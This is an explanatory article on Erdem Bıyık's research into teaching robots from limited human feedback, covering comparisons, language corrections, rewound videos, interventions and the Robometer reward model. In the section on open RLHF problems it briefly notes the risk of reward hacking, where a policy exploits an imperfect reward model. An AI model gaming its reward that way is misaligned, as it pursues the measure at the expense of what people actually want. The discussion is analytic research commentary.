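Bıyık has spent much of his career on ways to learn from less human feedback, while the 2023 paper argues that some problems would remain even with plenty of it. He connected these two subjects in a talk at the University of Amsterdam that year, *Open Problems in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Potential Solutions for Data-Efficiency*. As the title suggests, asking people better questions mainly helps with the cost and quality of data.

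If a robot needs fewer answers, its designers can collect each one more carefully, and easier questions should lead to fewer careless mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite Bıyık's 2019 paper as a way to account for people's uncertainty. However, they warn that active learning with large neural networks relies on estimates of the network's confidence, which can be wrong. Most of the experiments behind Bıyık's question-asking methods used a weighted sum of a few features, so they don't show that the same reduction in answers is possible for chatbots.

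Better questions don't help when people are confident but wrong. Information gain favours questions that people can answer confidently, and the people watching the robot hand could have been sure it was reaching for the object.

Casper and colleagues give another example, in which action A is always worth 1 to an annotator. Action B looks worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the annotator overlooks its value and judges it worth 0. The annotator therefore prefers A 60% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's, even though B is worth at least 4 on average. Asking for more comparisons would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong ranking. In 2021, Bıyık and his co-authors proposed letting people say how much better one option is. This could help, but Casper and colleagues note that it requires a more complicated model of each person.

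These limits matter more for some tasks than for others. Most people can see whether a robot has put a bowl on a plate, but they may not notice a security flaw in a long computer program. The criticism that people can't judge difficult work therefore applies less to household robots than to language models, which are the paper's main subject.

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers found ways to choose better annotators and to stop reward models from learning some of the wrong causes. But the 2026 cube tests show that reward models trained only on comparisons still learn wrong causes. Choosing among annotators can't help if they all miss the same error. Asking for reasons doesn't work when the reasons are wrong. Both methods also leave a risk of reward hacking, because the policy still trains on an imperfect reward model.

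### Ties to AI safety groups

Bıyık's closest documented tie to AI safety research is his postdoctoral year at CHAI. He presented the rankings paper at the centre's annual workshop in 2022 and served on its programme committee in 2023. In his 2024 CV, he also lists mentoring three undergraduates in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, on inferring the reward functions of several agents from their behaviour. In 2022, he reviewed papers for a machine learning safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The rankings paper acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

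The news page of LIRA Lab lists no public statement by Bıyık on AI risk or governance apart from the 2023 paper.

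## Teaching robots without expert demonstrations

When someone compares two behaviours, a robot learns which one they prefer, but not what was wrong with the other. At USC, Bıyık has looked for more informative kinds of feedback that people can give without needing more skill.

In his 2025 article in *AI Magazine*, Bıyık divides robot learning into three stages. A manufacturer first trains a general model on a large dataset. The owner then adapts it to particular tasks, and afterwards the robot keeps learning from the owner's corrections. Bıyık criticizes the usual approach to the second stage, in which researchers collect hundreds of high-quality demonstrations for each new task, mostly by teleoperation, because everyday users can't do that.

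Comparisons alone don't solve the problem. As in his thesis, Bıyık acknowledges that they carry little information, calling it "extremely limited" compared with expert demonstrations. He adds that they aren't a natural way to teach, since people usually teach each other by talking or by doing the task themselves.

### Saying what to change

The lab's first answer was to let people say how a behaviour should change, for example "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, taught a robot to use such sentences as follows:

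1. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. The sentence doesn't have to describe an improvement.
2. One neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into another list, ψ. Training makes ψ point in the same direction as the difference between the two trajectories.
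3. A user watches one trajectory and says what to change. The algorithm adds the two lists, and φ + ψ represents an imaginary trajectory with that change.
4. The reward model learns to score the imaginary trajectory above the original. It also learns to score it above the trajectories that other sentences would have produced, because the user could have asked for those changes and didn't.

The extra information comes from the last step. Suppose each list had only two numbers, for speed and gentleness. A robot arm sets down a bowl in a run encoded as (0.8, 0.1), and the user says "be gentler", encoded as (0, 1). Adding the two lists gives an imaginary run, (0.8, 1.1). If the user had said "go faster", encoded as (1, 0), the imaginary run would have been (1.8, 0.1). If the reward is a weighted sum of the two numbers, preferring (0.8, 1.1) to the original run means that gentleness has a positive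 weight. Preferring it to (1.8, 0.1) means that gentleness has a larger weight than speed. Comparing the original run only with a gentler one would show just that gentleness has a positive weight.

Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comparisons and 20 pieces of language feedback; half started with comparisons and half with language. Language scored 23.9% higher on average in their survey answers. It also took 11.3% less time per answer, including typing, because people had to watch only one trajectory. Nine people found language time-efficient and only one said the same of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient.

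In the 2025 article, Bıyık describes learning from language as "almost 2× faster" than learning from comparisons. The user study supports a smaller gain. Answers took 11.3% less time, which made them about 1.13 times as fast.

Yang and colleagues also chose the comparisons at random, so they didn't test language against the information gain method that Bıyık had developed at Stanford. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted that method to choose which trajectory to show before asking for language feedback. People's ratings were 8.31% higher than when the robot chose at random. In the paper's simulations, however, the comparisons were still random, so it remains unclear how much better language is than well-chosen comparisons.

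The user needs no robotics training, but someone has to collect data for the robot first. For the spoon task, Yang and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and the model can only handle feedback about objects in that data.

### Learning from videos played backwards

A user may want a robot to do something new instead of adjusting what it already does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, designed a reward model that scores a robot's attempts at a new task from a written instruction:

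1. People give about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks in the place where the robot will work. The researchers add about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings.
2. The reward model learns to estimate progress from a video and an instruction. In a successful video with T frames, the correct answer at frame t is t/T. If the instruction describes a different task, the correct answer is always zero.
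3. The algorithm creates artificial failures by playing part of a successful video backwards.
4. The reward model scores the demonstrations, and the robot uses the scores to learn a starting policy.
5. For a new task, the user gives only an instruction. The robot practises, and the reward model scores each attempt.

Without rewinding, a reward model trained only on successes may learn that progress always goes up. For example, if a robot grips a cup at frame 6 of a ten-frame video, the algorithm can play frames 1 to 6 and then frames 5, 4 and 3, which looks like the robot dropping the cup. The correct progress rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and falls back to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without.

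An hour of practice on a real pair of robot arms raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12% to 68%. The rate rose only from 8% to 10% with the reward model that had been the best alternative in simulation. Two of the tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, resembled ones in the training data. The other three are better evidence for learning without new demonstrations because they tested new clutter, a new arrangement of objects and new wording.

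ReWiND still needs a person to put the objects back after each attempt and tell the robot when it has succeeded. This replaces an expert's demonstrations with an hour of a less skilled person's time. The method also depends on a reasonable starting policy. Zhang and colleagues found that ReWiND didn't help a robot that was confidently doing the wrong task.

### What an interruption means

While a robot works, its owner will sometimes take over to prevent a mistake. Many earlier methods learn only from these interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue in *MILE* that the rest of the time is informative too, because a person who could have stepped in but didn't was presumably satisfied.

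They model the decision to intervene as a choice between two actions. The person compares what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, since they have to decide before seeing its next move. In simplified form,

P(intervene) = Φ(V_person − V_robot − c),

where V_person is the value of the person's own action, V_robot is the value of the action they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The full model averages over the actions that each might take.

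For example, the arm might be moving quickly towards a glass bowl at the edge of a table. The person's own action is worth 5, the action they expect from the robot is worth 2, and taking over carries a penalty of 1. The probability that the person intervenes is Φ(2), or about 98%. If the bowl is plastic, a collision matters less, so the robot's expected action might be worth 4.5 and the probability would fall to Φ(−0.5), or about 31%.

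Training applies this reasoning in reverse. One network represents the robot's policy and also approximates what the person would do. A second represents what the person expects the robot to do. The algorithm adjusts both networks until they predict when the person took over, and adjusts the policy to match what the person did at those moments. After training, the robot needs only the policy.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three trajectories each, while the methods they compared it with improved little. In a separate study with ten people, who intervened 30% to 40% of the time, the model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This result is stronger evidence for the model than the simulations, in which simulated people intervened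 according to the model itself.

MILE used only twelve trajectories, but the robot started with a policy trained on 120 demonstrations that people had recorded with a virtual reality headset. That policy couldn't complete the task, so MILE made a real difference, but it still needed demonstrations.

The model also accounts only for the current moment, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. It assumes that people know roughly what the robot will do, so each participant watched three runs beforehand. In a home, someone might not intervene because they have stopped paying attention, and MILE would treat that as approval.

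### Hands, eyes and limited controls

People can also teach by doing the task themselves. Hong, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *HAND Me the Data*, matched the path of a person's hand in one video to similar movements in old robot recordings, then trained the robot on those. One participant who knew the system taught a robot a long carrot-blending task in under four minutes, with a success rate above 70%. Two others recorded ten hand demonstrations in two or three minutes, compared with 10 to 14 minutes by teleoperation. Both had teleoperated robots before, so the study doesn't show how a beginner would do.

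The lab also tracks where people look to find out which parts of a scene matter for a task. Bıyık writes that this improved the data efficiency of learning from demonstrations by more than 25% with no extra effort from the person. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, listed by USC LiraLab as a 2026 paper, is about learning from people who can't demonstrate everything the robot can do.

### The case for collecting far more data

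Many companies are instead collecting far more demonstrations, along with video of people doing everyday tasks. If a robot could already set a bowl on a plate in any kitchen, its owner would have much less to teach it. The manufacturer would pay for the data once and every customer would benefit. Expert demonstrations are also the richest kind of feedback, as Bıyık acknowledges.

Human video makes this approach cheaper because people can record it without a robot. Another USC group trained Ψ0, a model for humanoid robots, on 800 hours of human video and only 30 hours of robot data. The cost of teleoperation is a weaker objection to models like this.

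In the Lira Lab's own experiments, too, a small amount of feedback works because someone has already collected much more data. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Open X-Embodiment recordings from ReWiND's training data, its estimates of progress on unfamiliar tasks became less accurate. They also found that the better a robot's starting policy was at a new task, the better the robot learned that task. HAND retrieves movements from about 50,000 time steps of teleoperated recordings and can't teach a robot a movement that is missing from them.

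But a larger dataset doesn't show what a particular owner wants. A robot might have seen thousands of people put away bananas and still not know which shelf its owner uses. It may also fail in ways its training data doesn't cover, and somebody then has to correct it.

Both sides accept the first stage of Bıyık's scheme, in which a manufacturer trains a general model on a lot of data. When that model does badly in someone's home, one side would collect more expert data and the other would let the owner teach the robot. The best choice depends on how much people's wishes differ and how quickly general models improve. Better general models could even help Bıyık's case, because a robot that is nearly right needs only a small correction from its owner.

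The main experiments on these methods mostly compare one kind of light feedback or one reward model with another, so they don't settle the question. A more direct test would give one robot hundreds of expert demonstrations and another a few hours with an untrained user, then compare the results and the cost.

### Comparing a million trajectories

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. Bıyık and two other senior researchers supervised the project equally. The team used comparisons, the basic tool of Bıyık's Stanford research, to train a reward model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot.

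The researchers started from a weakness in methods like ReWiND. Progress is easy to label in a successful demonstration but much harder to label in a failed one. If an arm lifts a bowl, drops it and reaches for it again, it isn't obvious what progress score each frame should get. A successful run is still clearly better, so comparisons let the researchers use failures they would otherwise have thrown away.

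Robometer works in four steps:

1. The algorithm picks two videos and an instruction. It labels one video as better using what is already known about them: a success beats a failure, the requested task beats a different one, and a normal video beats a rewound one.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text, watches both videos and predicts which is better.
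3. The same model estimates progress and success at each frame of the first video. It learns progress from successful demonstrations and other recordings with known scores.
4. When a robot practises, the model watches a single video of the attempt, and its progress estimates serve as rewards.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A score of 1 means the ranking was perfect, and 0 means it had no relation to the correct one.

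| Training | Unseen simulated tasks | Videos from new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Comparisons helped even without real failures, and adding them helped further. Large-scale training mattered at least as much. Replacing the vision-language model with an enlarged version of ReWiND's network reduced the score on new scenes to 0.01.

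The rewards also worked on a real robot. On a simple task, at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer raised the success rate of π0, a general policy, from 20% to 85%. Practice with RoboReward, a rival reward model, raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. Robometer also detected success by itself, a job that ReWiND leaves to a person, though someone still had to reset the scene.

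This is good evidence that comparisons remain useful with very large datasets. It is weaker evidence that they help robots learn what individual people want, because the project collected no new preferences from people. The labels record whether a robot did the task, so they don't show whether an owner wants the bowl set down gently or quickly. Robometer could teach a robot the task, and the owner could then use language or interventions to adjust how the robot does it, but Liang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

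Robometer can also miss problems that a camera doesn't show, such as a weak grip, until the object slips. It may fail to recognize rare kinds of failure, and its training doesn't cover safety-critical situations.

### Robot hands for ship maintenance

Bıyık's next large project will test these ideas on the harder movements of robot hands with several fingers. The Office of Naval Research is funding the three-year, $750,000 project. Tang reports that Bıyık wants the hands to use tools like hammers and to tighten knobs and bolts, both on moving ship decks and in busy kitchens. He plans to combine demonstrations that people give with their own hands and corrections they speak while the robot works. He says he wants to make robot learning "more aligned with how humans teach each other". The lab plans to release its tools and datasets.

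The project, announced in April 2026, has no results yet. It will be a demanding test because one misplaced finger can ruin a precise task. Hong and colleagues note that the hand paths they used contain no explicit information about the gripper, and a camera can't directly measure how hard a finger is pressing. A person can say "hold it more loosely", but the robot will need a way to sense how tightly it is holding the bolt.
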